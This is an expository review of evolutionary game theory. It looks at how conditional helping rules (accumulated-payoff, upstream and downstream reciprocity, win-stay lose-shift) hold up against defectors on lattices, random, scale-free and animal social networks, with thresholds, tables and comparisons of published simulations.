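On a lattice with four neighbours per player, the threshold for any help to survive is 4 divided by the largest adjacency eigenvalue of the block. The threshold for full cooperation depends on the player with the fewest conditional neighbours.

| Conditional players, surrounded by defectors | Largest adjacency eigenvalue | Some help survives if b/c is above | Everyone in the block always helps if b/c is at least |
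|---|---|---|---|
| One player | 0 | never | never |
| A pair | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2-by-2 block | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3-by-3 block | 2.83 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 5-by-5 block | 3.46 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 10-by-10 block | 3.84 | 1.04 | 2 |
| The whole lattice, no defectors | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The survival threshold is 1/cos(π/(k + 1)) both for a block with k players on each side and for a stretch of k conditional players on a ring. It is 1.11 for a stretch of six and 1.08 for a stretch of seven, so at b/c = 1.1 some help survived only in the stretch of seven.

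The shape of a group of conditional players matters as well as its size. Nine in a single row need a b/c above 2.10, compared with 1.41 for the three-by-three block, because every player in the row has at least two defecting neighbours. Enlarging a square block does not make full cooperation easier, because its corner players always have two defecting neighbours out of four.

Between the two thresholds, the three-by-three block cooperates partially. At b/c = 1.5, the centre grants every request, the side players grant 86 per cent and the corners 64 per cent. As b/c falls towards 1.41, the centre still grants every request, but the side players' rate falls to 71 per cent and the corners' to 50 per cent, which brings the average for the nine players to about 65 per cent. Just below 1.41, the players grant no requests in the steady state.

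This sudden drop is typical of the rule in the donation game, because help needs a strong node to continue and so cannot shrink gradually to nothing as b/c falls. The collapse can be slow, though. At b/c = 1.4, with a cost of 1 and a steepness κ of 1, the centre of the block still grants about 1.4 per cent of requests after 10,000 rounds. In a short simulation, a group just below its threshold could easily look like one that is still cooperating.

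### What the conditional players could agree on

Economists use almost the same condition to study negotiations. Elliott and Golub (2021), in *A Network Approach to Public Goods*, consider people whose efforts, such as cutting pollution, benefit others, but who each lose by making the effort alone. Their benefits matrix records how much effort each person would give in return for one unit of somebody else's. Starting from no effort, the group can make some members better off without making any worse off exactly when the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1.

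The benefits matrix contains the payoffs from others divided by each player's own cost, so the critical value is 1 instead of 0. For the donation game, the two conditions give the same threshold. Conditional players in a connected group therefore stop helping only when every agreement among them would leave at least one of them worse off. They reach this outcome without negotiating or knowing who the defectors are.

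Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, explains the eigenvalue through cycles, in which each person's effort benefits the next and the last person's effort benefits the first. The eigenvalue is larger when the long cycles are more valuable. Golub calls a person essential if the eigenvalue falls from above 1 to below 1 when that person can make no effort. In one example with four people, the person who gives the smallest benefits is the only essential one, because every cycle passes through that person.

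Planted defectors can make no effort, so the harm they do depends on the cycles they interrupt. On the chessboard, they interrupt every cycle. A defector at the hub of a star also interrupts every cycle, so the hub is essential, but no single outer player on a large star is. The number of links a defector has is an imperfect guide to the damage, because a player with few links may be the only connection that completes a cycle.

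### Defectors beside the hubs

Stojkoski and colleagues simulated 100 players on regular, random and scale-free graphs with an average degree of 5, and averaged the results over 100 graphs of each kind. They tested donation rounds alone, public goods rounds alone and an even random mixture of the two. In a donation round, each player chooses a random neighbour and, with its current probability of helping, gives up 1 so that the neighbour receives α. In a public goods round, each player divides its contribution equally among its own project and those of its neighbours. Each project multiplies its funds by α and gives the proceeds to one player chosen at random from the owner and the owner's neighbours. In both kinds of round, α is the ratio of benefit to cost.

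The defectors were the players with the highest d/z, which is degree divided by neighbourhood importance index. Since z is the sum of 1/degree over a player's neighbours, d/z is the harmonic mean of the neighbours' degrees, an average that gives more weight to small values. In the paper, each player also counts as its own neighbour, which adds one to every degree and includes the player in the average.

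A player scores high on d/z if its neighbours have many links, even if it has few itself. Counting self-links, a player whose four neighbours have 40, 30, 20 and 10 links scores about 12.7, while a hub whose 40 neighbours have four links each scores about 5.1. The criterion therefore tends to put defectors beside hubs instead of on them. On a star with 100 outer players, it would rank the hub last.

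The reason for the criterion is that in the public goods game, part of a player's contribution comes back. If everyone has five neighbours, each contribution goes to six projects, and each project returns its proceeds to the contributor one time in six. A contribution of 1 therefore returns α/6 on average, so once α is above 6, contributing is worthwhile even if nobody else does. In general, this threshold is d/z when there are only public goods rounds. Stojkoski and colleagues chose the players with the highest threshold as defectors, because they face the dilemma over the widest range of α. In rounds of pure donation nothing comes back, so the criterion is just one way of choosing positions and not necessarily the most harmful one.

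For some help to survive, the random graph needed the lowest α, the regular graph a higher one, and the scale-free graph the highest. This order was the same for all three mixtures of donations and public goods.

Which graph reached full cooperation most easily depended on the game. With donations only, it was the regular graph, followed by the random graph and then the scale-free one. With public goods rounds included, the scale-free graph did better when about half the players defected, and the random graph did best when most of them did. A likely reason is that the criterion leaves players with a low d/z as the cooperators, and they recover more of their own contributions. On a regular graph, everyone has the same d/z, so the remaining players have no such advantage.

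Stojkoski and colleagues attribute the order of collapse to the amount of help each player would receive if all conditional players always helped. In their account, the random graph has the most players for whom this amount is high, so it is the last to lose all help. But the amount is only an upper limit, because it ignores whether the neighbours can keep helping. The centre of the three-by-three block has four conditional neighbours, so by this measure it could go on helping at any b/c above 1, yet all help in the block dies out when b/c is below 1.41. The eigenvalue accounts for the neighbours' losses, and their neighbours' losses too.

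### Why the scale-free graph changed places

Random graphs withstood defectors better than regular ones in both sets of simulations. Only the scale-free graph changed rank, from most robust to least. The two studies differ in how they measured survival, where they placed the defectors, which game the players played and how many neighbours the players had, and any of these differences could matter.

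The difference in measures explains little. Utkovski and colleagues counted the graphs without a strong node, and Stojkoski and colleagues looked for the point at which all help disappears, but under this rule the two conditions almost always occur together.

Placement is the most obvious candidate explanation, and it is known to matter on scale-free graphs under other rules. Perc (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation on scale-free networks subject to error and attack*, simulated 5,000 players who imitate one another in a prisoner's dilemma with T = b, R = 1 and P = S = 0. Removing up to 6 per cent of the players at random barely changed the share of cooperators. Removing the 3 per cent with the most links cut it by 87 per cent at b = 2, the strongest temptation in the simulations. The network also breaks into separate pieces when about that many hubs are removed. However, Perc deleted the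 hubs themselves, and deleted players cannot exploit their neighbours as defectors do. The result makes it plausible that placement matters under the accumulated-payoff rule, but does not show that defectors placed beside hubs would have such an effect.

The game also changed, which reversed the effect of a high z. In the game of Utkovski and colleagues, players ask for help, so a high z raises a player's costs. In the donation rounds of Stojkoski and colleagues, players choose whom to give to and each pays for at most one gift per round, so a player with a high z can expect many gifts. A player with few links, several of them to hubs, has a low z, and therefore low costs in the first game and low income in the second.

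Suppose two conditional players are neighbours, and each is also linked to three defecting hubs with twelve links apiece. Both players have a z of 1/4 + 3/12 = 0.5. In the asking game, the hubs seldom ask them for help, and the pair keeps helping if b/c is above 2. In the giving game, each player gives three quarters of its gifts to the hubs, and the pair needs b/c above 4 to keep helping. The scale-free graph has many such positions, and they protect cooperation only in the asking game.

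The simulations without defectors support the same conclusion. At low b/c, Utkovski and colleagues found more strong nodes on scale-free graphs than on random ones. In the corresponding runs by Stojkoski and colleagues, random graphs had more full cooperators than scale-free ones at low α, even with donations only. Placement cannot have caused this reversal, because these runs had no defectors. We would expect it from the difference between the games, although the graphs also differed in average degree (8 and 5) and size (1,000 and 100 players).

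With defectors present, the two changes may reinforce each other. A player with a few well-connected neighbours is one of the safest cooperators in the asking game, but its high d/z would make it one of the first to defect in the simulations of Stojkoski and colleagues.

The effect of average degree is harder to judge. If half the players, chosen at random, always defect, about 3 per cent of conditional players with five neighbours have no conditional neighbour, compared with 0.4 per cent of those with eight. Sparse graphs therefore break up into isolated groups more easily, but it is unclear whether this hurts scale-free graphs more than others.

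Neither study separated these causes. Utkovski and colleagues used only random placement and the asking game, and their runs with defectors all had an average degree of 8. Stojkoski and colleagues varied the mixture of donations and public goods, which did not change the order of collapse, but they used only one placement criterion and one average degree. They acknowledge that the threshold for full cooperation depends on which players defect. *Cooperation dynamics of generalized reciprocity on complex networks* (Stojkoski, 2020) repeats the comparison with the same placement. The missing tests would take little computation, because each combination of graph, game and set of defectors requires only the largest eigenvalue of one matrix, not a simulation of the players.

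## Help-anyone rules when defection can spread

Utkovski and colleagues assumed that evolution had already established the accumulated-payoff rule, so no player in their model copies the defectors, however much the defectors earn. Once players can copy more successful neighbours, a helper has to avoid losses and also earn about as much as the defectors it competes with.

Withstanding defectors is difficult for any rule of the form "help anyone if someone has helped you". Yet the rats that Rutte and Taborsky trained behave this way, and Iwagami and Masuda (2009), in *Upstream reciprocity in heterogeneous networks*, cite laboratory experiments in which people who had just received help were more willing to help someone else fill in a tedious survey. Much of the theory therefore looks for conditions under which such a rule can survive.

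### The defector's advantage in a mixed population

Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity*, consider a very large population where anyone can meet anyone. A share x of the players are experience-based helpers, who help their next partner if their last one helped them, and the rest always defect. At any moment, a share h of the helpers has just received help and is willing to give it.

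Every player meets a willing helper with probability xh and so receives bxh on average. Defectors receive as much as anyone else, because experience-based helpers ignore whom they are helping. Only the helpers pay for help, at an average cost of ch:

payoff of an experience-based helper = bxh − ch

payoff of a defector = bxh

The defector is always ahead by ch, whatever the values of b and x. In the replicator equation, the standard model of selection in large populations, a type spreads at a rate proportional to its payoff advantage, which here gives

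dx/dt = −ch × x(1 − x)

This is negative whenever both types are present, so experience-based helpers decline at any b/c. Mutation can maintain only a small share of them. If a small fraction μ of each type turns into the other per unit of time, the helpers' share settles near μ/(ch), which is about 2 per cent for c = 0.1, h = 0.5 and μ = 0.001.

The calculation treats h as constant, although h should fall as defectors multiply and more encounters end in refusal. The helpers' disadvantage, ch, then shrinks too, so some experience-based helpers may persist, but only because they have stopped helping.

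The calculation also assumes that helping someone does not affect the help one receives later. This is true in an infinite mixed population, where a favour passed from stranger to stranger practically never comes back. Most attempts to rescue the rule drop this assumption.

### Small groups and short cycles

In a model that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published in 1989, N players stand in a ring and each can help only the next one. Everybody helps in the first round and afterwards helps only after receiving help in the previous round. Play continues for another round with probability w. If everyone follows the rule, each player earns b − c per round, or (b − c)/(1 − w) over the whole game. A single defector receives help for N − 1 rounds, until its refusal has travelled round the ring, and earns b(1 − w^(N−1))/(1 − w). Following the rule therefore pays better if

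w^(N−1) > c/b

At w = 0.9 and b/c = 3, this holds for rings of up to 11 players. Raising b/c to 10 extends the limit only to 22.

*Evolution of cooperation by generalized reciprocity* (2005), by Pfeiffer, Rutte and colleagues, reports a similar result for small groups whose members repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. Cooperation could emerge and persist in these groups even though players reacted only to their last encounter, which might have been with a different partner.

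In the evolutionary simulations of Barta and colleagues, helping based on an internal state could evolve in small steps. Utkovski and colleagues cite Barta's condition as b/c > (v + n²)/(v − n²), where n is the size of the group and v the number of interactions. With 100 interactions, b/c must be above 1.67 in a group of five and above 9.5 in a group of nine, and no b/c is enough in a group of ten or more. Large groups can sustain the rule only if the number of interactions exceeds the square of the group's size.

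Real social networks are large but contain many triangles, in which a favour can return after three steps. Masuda (2011), in *Clustering in large networks does not promote upstream reciprocity*, tested whether they are enough to sustain cooperation. Masuda extended Boyd and Richerson's model to any network by letting each player divide the help it passes on among its neighbours, and calculated the w above which no player would gain by switching to defection. On networks of 20 and 200 players, triangles lowered this threshold only slightly. As the networks grew, the threshold approached 1 with or without triangles, except on a ring lattice without random links, where most players are many steps apart. Below the threshold, one player's switch gave others a reason to switch too, until everyone defected.

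### How often help returns to the helper

van Doorn and Taborsky let defectors multiply and found conditions under which the rule could persist even in fairly large networks. In their model, one player starts a chain of help, each experience-based helper passes it on to a random neighbour, and the chain ends when it reaches a defector. Suppose that help returns to a helper r times on average before the chain ends. The helper then pays r + 1 times and receives help r times, so helping pays if rb > (r + 1)c, or

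b/c > (r + 1)/r

The ratio b/c must exceed 2 if help returns once per chain on average, and 5 if it returns once in four chains. In an infinite mixed population, help never returns (r = 0), so no value of b/c is enough.

Help returns more often when helpers are common. When they are rare, help mostly returns directly from the neighbour who received it, which requires that neighbour to be a helper and to choose the original giver from all its own neighbours. If one player in ten is a helper and everyone has eight neighbours, the chance of this is 1/10 × 1/8, so b/c would have to exceed about 80 for selection to favour helpers. On each network, selection therefore favours helpers over defectors only when the share of helpers exceeds a critical value.

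In calculations for an observed network of 62 bottlenose dolphins with 159 companionships, selection favoured the helpers once they made up 44 per cent of the population at b/c = 10. The critical share was 71 per cent at b/c = 5 and 92 per cent at b/c = 2.5.

Helpers nevertheless predominated in simulations on the dolphin network at b/c = 5. Nearly all the players were usually of one type, but chance occasionally carried the population across the critical share. Defectors gave way to helpers about once in 11,000 generations and helpers to defectors about once in 37,000, so helpers made up 75 per cent of the population over the long run. The switch to helpers was more frequent because rare helpers seldom receive help and so seldom give any, which makes selection against them weak. When helpers are common, a defector interrupts many chains, and selection against it is strong. But the crossings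 depend on chance, which has much less influence in a large population.

The simulations placed offspring at random nodes each generation, so helpers could not benefit from settling among their relatives, and the network affected the outcome only through the routes that help took. Helpers became established more easily in sparse networks, because a neighbour with few links is more likely to return a favour. Division into communities did little for rare helpers, but once helpers were common, it confined a defector's damage mostly to its own community. Long-distance links had the opposite effect because they let more individuals exploit an act of help.

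Nearly all of 19 observed vertebrate networks had a structure that would make it hard for defectors to invade established helpers. One exception was a colony of Bechstein's bats with two clear communities. The only bat connecting them had more links than any other, so chains of help passed easily between the communities.

### Clusters and hubs

Imitation between neighbours adds network reciprocity. Martin Nowak and Sebastien Roch combined it with generalized reciprocity in a 2007 model, in which players on a line start chains of help and pass help on with probability p. Iwagami and Masuda give the b/c that such players need to withstand defectors under weak selection:

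b/c > (8 + 2p + 8√(1 − p²)) / (3 + 4p + √(1 − p²))

At p = 0, players start chains but never pass help on, and the threshold is 4. The degree rule under imitation, k + 2, gives the same threshold for plain cooperators with two neighbours each. As p rises, the threshold falls to 2.12 at p = 0.8 and 1.43 at p = 1, so passing help on makes cooperation considerably easier, but in this model clustering supports cooperation even without it. Nowak and Roch concluded that generalized reciprocity evolves only in combination with another mechanism, such as clustering or direct reciprocity, in which two players repeatedly help each other.

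Iwagami and Masuda simulated the same game with 10,000 players on five kinds of network. "Generous" players always started a chain and passed on help 80 per cent of the time, while defectors never started a chain or passed on help. In each round, 200 random players compared themselves with their highest-earning neighbour and copied that neighbour if it had earned more. Generous players took over at the lowest b/c on the scale-free network, followed by a simple ring, a ring with eight neighbours per player and a square lattice with eight. On the simple ring, the threshold was about 2.6. On a random regular graph, generous players did not survive even at b/c = 10.

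On the scale-free network, generous players took over at b/c = 1.5 after starting as half the population, although defectors earned more than generous players with the same number of links. Chains pass through hubs most often, and each passage earns a generous player b − c. A generous hub therefore earns a lot, so its neighbours copy it and then send it more help. A defecting hub also earns a lot at first, but neighbours who copy it stop helping it. Generous players held most of the hubs by round 200 and the whole network by about round 2,400, even though defectors had a higher average payoff throughout.

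This is the opposite of Masuda's later result, in which scale-free networks needed a higher w than regular ones. The two models differ in how players change strategy. In Masuda's model, each player calculates whether defecting would benefit it in its own position. Defecting often benefits players with few links, because they interrupt few chains and lose little help in return. Under imitation, the same players copy a successful hub without considering that its success comes from its many links.

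Iwagami and Masuda say a major limitation of their study is that players compare total earnings. They expected the advantage of scale-free networks to shrink or disappear if players compared earnings per link, as it does in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The advantage over rings also depended on how players copied each other, because under two forms of imitation with more randomness, generous players on rings needed a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) about as low as on the scale-free network, or lower.

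### The number of neighbours that suits experience-based helpers

Dubey and Chakraborty varied the number of neighbours directly, using random regular graphs on which every player has k neighbours. Each linked pair met on average once per generation, and one player could then help the other at b/c = 10. An experience-based helper became willing to help after receiving help and unwilling after being refused it. Selection and mutation then changed some or all of the players' types.

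The simulations moved from one generation to the next in three ways. In full replacement, every player took a new type from its neighbourhood at once and was more likely to copy higher earners, and all experience-based helpers became willing again. In the other two schemes, only about a tenth of the players updated per generation, by comparing payoffs with a neighbour. Under general forgetting, everyone still started the next generation willing, while under lasting memory only newcomers did and the others kept their state from the end of the previous one.

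| Change of generations | Best degree without reputation-based helpers | Best degree with them | Their effect on the number of experience-based helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 3 | 4 | Increase |
| Partial replacement, general forgetting | 2 | About 5 | Increase |
| Partial replacement, lasting memory | 3 | 3 | Decrease |

The best degree is the number of neighbours at which experience-based helpers were most common in a population of 150. Without reputation-based helpers, who help only players with a good reputation, defectors usually dominated. Under full replacement, experience-based helpers and actual help both peaked at three neighbours, and there was almost no help at higher degrees.

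Dubey and Chakraborty explain the peak by two opposing effects. Experience-based helpers in a cluster keep renewing one another's willingness to help, and players with more neighbours form these clusters more easily. But more neighbours also mean more links to defectors, who receive help and make the helpers unwilling. When each player has two neighbours, the players form rings, where a cluster can only be a row with a possible defector at either end. Full replacement breaks up these rows quickly, so three neighbours are better than two. Under partial replacement with general forgetting, the rows last longer and two neighbours are best. Two is the minimum for a connected regular graph of this size, so the best degree in that case is not intermediate.

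To test the explanation, Dubey and Chakraborty divided the average size of the helpers' clusters by the number of links between helpers and defectors. Without reputation-based helpers, this ratio peaked at the observed best degree in all three schemes. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities come from the same simulations as the result they are meant to explain, and clusters tend to be larger wherever helpers are more common. With reputation-based helpers, an extended version of the ratio matched under full replacement but peaked near degree nine instead of five under general forgetting. For lasting memory, they returned to the simpler ratio, which fitted.

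When memory was lasting and there were no reputation-based helpers, experience-based helpers remained numerous even in dense networks, and at three neighbours they outnumbered defectors. But at higher degrees there was almost no help. Most experience-based helpers had met a defector and become permanently unwilling, so they earned about as much as defectors and selection barely acted against them. At low degrees, the unwilling players at the edge of a cluster also protected the willing ones inside it, because they gave defectors nothing.

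### Adding players who look at reputations

Reputation-based helping is also called downstream reciprocity. In these simulations, everybody knows everybody's last action as a potential helper, and a reputation-based helper helps anyone whose last action was to help. Reputation-based helpers therefore soon stop helping defectors, but they still help experience-based helpers who have recently helped somebody.

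The replicator calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a share y of the population is reputation-based and that a share g of the experience-based helpers has a good reputation. Experience-based helpers then receive an extra bgy per encounter, which defectors do not get, and they do better than defectors if

y > ch/(bg)

With b/c = 10, h = 0.7 and g = 0.8, reputation-based helpers need to make up only about 9 per cent of the population. The ratio b/c cancelled out when there were only experience-based helpers and defectors, but it matters here because only some players receive benefits.

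In the simulations, adding reputation-based helpers raised the total amount of help under all three schemes, but it increased the number of experience-based helpers only when everyone started each generation willing to help and with a good reputation. Under lasting memory, experience-based helpers who had met defectors stopped helping and got a bad reputation. Reputation-based helpers then refused to help them, as they did with defectors, and took over almost completely in large mixed populations.

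Reputation-based helpers also harm their own reputations when they refuse to help defectors, because every refusal counts against them. Under general forgetting, this allowed experience-based helpers to outnumber them in large mixed populations. More refined norms would excuse refusing a defector, but Dubey and Chakraborty left these for later work, along with cases where players disagree about someone's reputation.

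### How much protection the accumulated-payoff rule still gives

The accumulated-payoff rule prevents lasting losses, but imitation depends on relative payoffs, and there the rule offers much less protection.

In the fully linked network of 101 players with 50 defectors, each conditional player earned 0.05 per round at b = 2.1 and c = 1, against 1.07 for a defector. A player who could compare these payoffs would have good reason to switch to defecting. If players switch so rarely that everyone's help settles between switches, helping is still just profitable when 49 conditional players are left, because each has 48 conditional neighbours out of 100 and receives 2.1 × 0.48 = 1.008 per round. After one more player switches, each remaining conditional player would receive only 0.987, which is less than the cost of helping, and all help eventually ceases.

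From then on, everyone earns zero and imitation no longer favours defection. The rule still has 48 followers, but none of them helps anybody. As in the simulations with lasting memory, the number of players who follow a conditional rule is a poor measure of how much they cooperate.

On a sparse network, followers of the rule can cluster, and whether defectors displace them depends on how strategies spread. Suppose a long row of conditional players borders a long row of defectors on a ring, and help again settles between changes. Neighbours compete for the site of a player who leaves, as in the degree rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues. If the front conditional player leaves, the competitors are the conditional player behind it, who earns b − c, and the front defector, who earns b/2. If the front defector leaves instead, the competitors are the front conditional player, who earns b/2 − c, and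 the next defector in the row, who earns nothing. The conditional players have the advantage in both cases if b/c is above 2, the same threshold that the degree rule gives for plain cooperators with two neighbours.

When b/c is below 2, the conditional player at the front breaks even by refusing some requests, but this does not stop defection from advancing. At b/c = 1.5, the defector beside it earns 0.56 per round and the conditional player behind it earns 0.31, in units of the cost of helping, so defectors tend to take over the site when the front player leaves. At b/c = 1.1, a row of seven conditional players on a ring could keep some help going against planted defectors, but the same row would tend to shrink if defection could spread.

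If players instead compare their own payoff with that of one neighbour, the rule fails on the ring at any b/c. Only the two players at the front have a neighbour of the other type, and the defector always earns more than the conditional player beside it. At b/c = 3, for example, the defector earns 1.5 and the conditional player 0.5. The most successful conditional players earn 2 each, but they are further back, where no defector can copy them.

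## Win-stay, lose-shift next to permanent defectors

A player who follows the accumulated-payoff rule but remembers only the last round copies its partner's last move. Under win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), a player also looks back only one round, but it repeats its own move after a high payoff and switches after a low one. In the donation game, a player's payoff is high exactly when its partner helped.

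| Own last move | Partner's last move | Payoff | Counts as | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | Helped | b − c | Win | Help |
| Refused | Helped | b | Win | Refuse |
| Helped | Refused | −c | Loss | Refuse |
| Refused | Refused | 0 | Loss | Help |

WSLS and copying differ only after the player itself has refused to help. A WSLS player who refused and still received help refuses again, while one who refused and received nothing helps in the next round.

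In *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov*, Kraines and Kraines (1993) studied a family of such strategies, which adjust their play in response to reward and punishment, as many animals do. WSLS is the member that learns immediately, and it is often called Pavlov, after the family. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) reports that WSLS was unexpectedly successful in long simulations with mutation and selection.

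The main strength of win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) is that it repairs mistakes. Suppose two WSLS players are helping each other and one refuses by accident. The one who refused has won, so refuses again, and the other has lost, so switches to refusing. Both then get nothing, so both switch, and two rounds after the mistake they are helping each other again. Two tit-for-tat players would take turns refusing until another mistake broke the pattern.

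WSLS players also exploit unconditional cooperators, because a player who defects against one by accident gets a high payoff and keeps defecting. Nowak and Sigmund count this as an advantage because it stops unconditional cooperators from spreading unnoticed among WSLS players and making the population easy for defectors to exploit.

### Why b/c must exceed 2

Against a player who always defects, WSLS alternates between helping and refusing. As Dyer and Mohanaraj (2011) describe in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on a Cycle*, the player helps and loses, refuses and gets nothing, treats that as a loss too, and helps again. It loses c every other round for as long as the game lasts, half of what an unconditional cooperator loses.

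Players in a population of WSLS earn b − c per round. A single unconditional defector among them earns b/2 per round on average, because WSLS players alternate between helping it and refusing. WSLS therefore resists defectors who can spread if b − c > b/2, or b/c > 2.

That holds for very long games. If each round leads to another with probability w, the defector collects b in the first, third and fifth rounds and so on, which adds up to b/(1 − w²), against (b − c)/(1 − w) for a WSLS player. The condition becomes

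b/c > 1 + 1/w

The threshold is 2.11 at w = 0.9 and 3 at w = 0.5, exactly 1 above that of tit-for-tat, which cooperates with a defector only once. With the payoffs of Axelrod's tournaments, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points per round, and a defector facing win-stay, lose-shift alternates between 5 and 1, which also averages 3. Since the defector gets the 5 first, it stays slightly ahead in any game that may end.

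The general result still holds when players occasionally make mistakes. In *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) let four strategies compete in a finite population with mutation and mistakes: always defect, always cooperate, tit-for-tat and WSLS. Selection favoured always defect when the benefit of cooperation was below a critical value, and WSLS when it was above. Selection never favoured tit-for-tat, but its presence lowered the benefit that WSLS needed. The result depends on both players moving at the same time. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, when partners take turns and sometimes make mistakes, no strategy with a one-round memory both sustains full cooperation and is evolutionarily stable.

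One remedy is to help less often after mutual refusal. A player using Dyer and Mohanaraj's "Rational Pavlov" does so only with probability p. Facing a permanent defector, such a player helps in a share p/(1 + p) of rounds, so the threshold in long games falls from 2 to 1 + p, or 1.25 at p = 0.25. But mutual help then takes longer to recover. At p = 0.25, two players who have both refused need 22 rounds on average to return to it, compared with one under ordinary WSLS, because both must take the chance in the same round. Dyer and Mohanaraj cite experiments in which people facing a permanent defector also helped only some of the time after mutual refusal, and those who did so were more successful than the others.

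These thresholds apply to defectors whom others can copy. Planted defectors can't be copied and only lower their neighbours' payoffs. If a WSLS player has four neighbours, one of them a permanent defector, and remembers each separately, it earns 3(b − c) from the other three and loses c/2 on average to the defector. Its total payoff is positive if b/c is above 1.17, and its cooperation with the other three is undisturbed. The defector can disrupt that cooperation when the player carries the same move from one neighbour to the next.

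### How long a network takes to reach full cooperation

A simple model of this spillover gives each player a single current move. At each step, the two players on a randomly chosen link play one round and update their moves by WSLS. If both cooperated, they keep cooperating. If only one defected, both defect next. If both defected, both cooperate next. The ratio b/c does not affect what follows, because WSLS depends only on which payoffs count as wins.

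The only state that no interaction between linked players can change is the one in which everybody cooperates. Any finite connected network eventually reaches it, but the time this takes depends heavily on the network's shape. In *Convergence of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2002), Dyer and colleagues proved two conjectures that Kittock had drawn from simulations. On a ring of n players, the number of steps grows no faster than about n log n. On a complete graph, where all players are linked, it grows at least as fast as 1.1 to the power n, so every ten additional players multiply this lower bound by about 2.6.

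The difference depends on whom the defectors are linked to. The number of defectors rises by one when a defector plays a cooperator and falls by two when two defectors play each other. A group of defectors therefore tends to grow if more than half of its link ends lead to cooperators, and to shrink if fewer do. On a ring, a lone defector tends to become a pair, a pair tends neither to grow nor to shrink, and any longer row tends to shrink. Defectors stay in short rows, which soon disappear by chance. On a complete graph, nearly all the links of a small group of defectors lead to cooperators, so defection grows until about half the players defect. Reaching full cooperation then requires a long run of luck against this trend.

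Dense connections slow cooperation down, but sparse ones do not always speed it up. In *Slow Emergence of Cooperation for Win-Stay Lose-Shift on Trees*, Mossel and Roch (2005) proved that the time to reach cooperation grows exponentially with the number of players whenever, over a wide enough range of group sizes, clearly more than half of each group's link ends lead outside it. This covers expander graphs, which have no bottlenecks. Random regular graphs are a common example.

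But they also found exponential times on some trees, which have as few links as a connected network can have. Their example is a "caterpillar", a row of hubs in which each hub also has many outer players with no other links. A defecting hub turns each cooperating outer player it meets to defection. When it meets a defecting outer player, both switch to cooperation, but the hub defects again when it meets another defecting outer player. Defection around each hub tends to increase until about half of its outer players defect. If chance clears defection from around one hub, the next hub along can bring it back. The time to clear the whole row grows exponentially with its length, even though each player's number of links stays the same.

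Dyer and Mohanaraj cite work by Istrate and colleagues showing that the process may never reach full cooperation if an adversary chooses which two players meet.

### Adding one permanent defector

These proofs assume that every player follows WSLS. Neither Dyer and colleagues nor Mossel and Roch include a player who never changes, but the effect of one follows from the transitions they use. A player who plays the permanent defector loses whether it cooperates or defects, so it switches its move every time. Full cooperation among the others is therefore no longer a resting state, and no network has any other resting state.

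On a ring of five where player 1 always defects, a possible sequence runs as follows (C is cooperate, D is defect).

| Link that plays | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | D | C | C | C | C |
| 1–2 | D | D | C | C | C |
| 2–3 | D | D | D | C | C |
| 1–2 | D | C | D | C | C |
| 3–4 | D | C | D | D | C |
| 3–4 | D | C | C | C | C |
| 5–1 | D | C | C | C | D |

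After the third move, player 3 defects, although both its neighbours cooperate and it has never met player 1. Two moves later the four conditional players are all cooperating again, but one move after that player 1 has caused new defections among them.

Solving for the long-run frequencies of all sixteen arrangements of the four conditional players gives an average cooperation rate of 61 per cent. The two players next to the permanent defector cooperate 55 per cent of the time and the two further away 67 per cent. All four cooperate at once about a fifth of the time.

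A longer ring should contain the disturbance better, because rows of defectors there tend to shrink as they move away from their source. On a large complete graph, one permanent defector hardly alters the usual state, in which about half the players defect, but it prevents the eventual escape to full cooperation. Even if everybody else happened to cooperate, the next meeting with the permanent defector would produce a second defector, and defection would tend to grow from there.

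Under WSLS, a defector's neighbour changes its move after every meeting with the defector, however much it earns elsewhere, so a higher b/c does not help. Under the accumulated-payoff rule, by contrast, a player with at least one helpful neighbour can keep helping all the time if b/c is high enough.

### Deciding what counts as a win

On a lattice where each player meets all four neighbours in every round, a player judges its total payoff against an aspiration level and is dissatisfied if the payoff falls below it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Win-stay-lose-learn promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, kept the win-stay rule but replaced lose-shift with imitation. Satisfied players repeat their strategy, and dissatisfied ones may imitate a random neighbour. The payoffs are T = b, R = 1 and P = S = 0, so b is again the temptation to defect. Half the players, scattered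 at random, start as defectors.

Liu and colleagues state the aspiration per neighbour; the table converts it to a total over four neighbours.

| Total payoff needed to be satisfied | Share of cooperators in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% at any temptation |
| 0.8 | 47% at any temptation |
| 1.6 | About 70% up to b = 1.6, then a sharp drop |
| 2.4 | Almost 100% up to b = 1.2, then a sharp drop |
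| 3.2 | Cooperation fails even just above b = 1 |

The jumps occur where a player's payoff reaches its aspiration level. At an aspiration of 2.4, a cooperator needs three cooperating neighbours to be satisfied. A defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 2b, so if b is below 1.2 it is dissatisfied and copies a cooperator who earns more. Once b reaches 1.2, the same defector is satisfied and keeps defecting. Very low aspirations preserve the initial mixture of strategies. When aspirations are very high, the rule becomes ordinary imitation, under which cooperators survive only below about b = 1.05.

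Win-stay, lose-shift is very good at spreading cooperation when aspirations are moderate. Liu and colleagues found that a two-by-two block of cooperators can take over a lattice of defectors if the total aspiration is above b and no more than 2. The four cooperators earn 2 each and are satisfied, while the defectors along the sides of the block earn b and are dissatisfied.

Their calculations also show how a permanent defector would fare, although they did not simulate one. Each neighbour of a lone defector surrounded by cooperators still has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. If the aspiration is 3 or less, these neighbours are satisfied and do not consider what the defector earns. A cooperator between two permanent defectors earns 2, so at an aspiration of 2.4 it would waver or defect, but its cooperating neighbours would still be satisfied with 3. In these cases, defection spreads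 no further than the permanent defectors' immediate neighbours.

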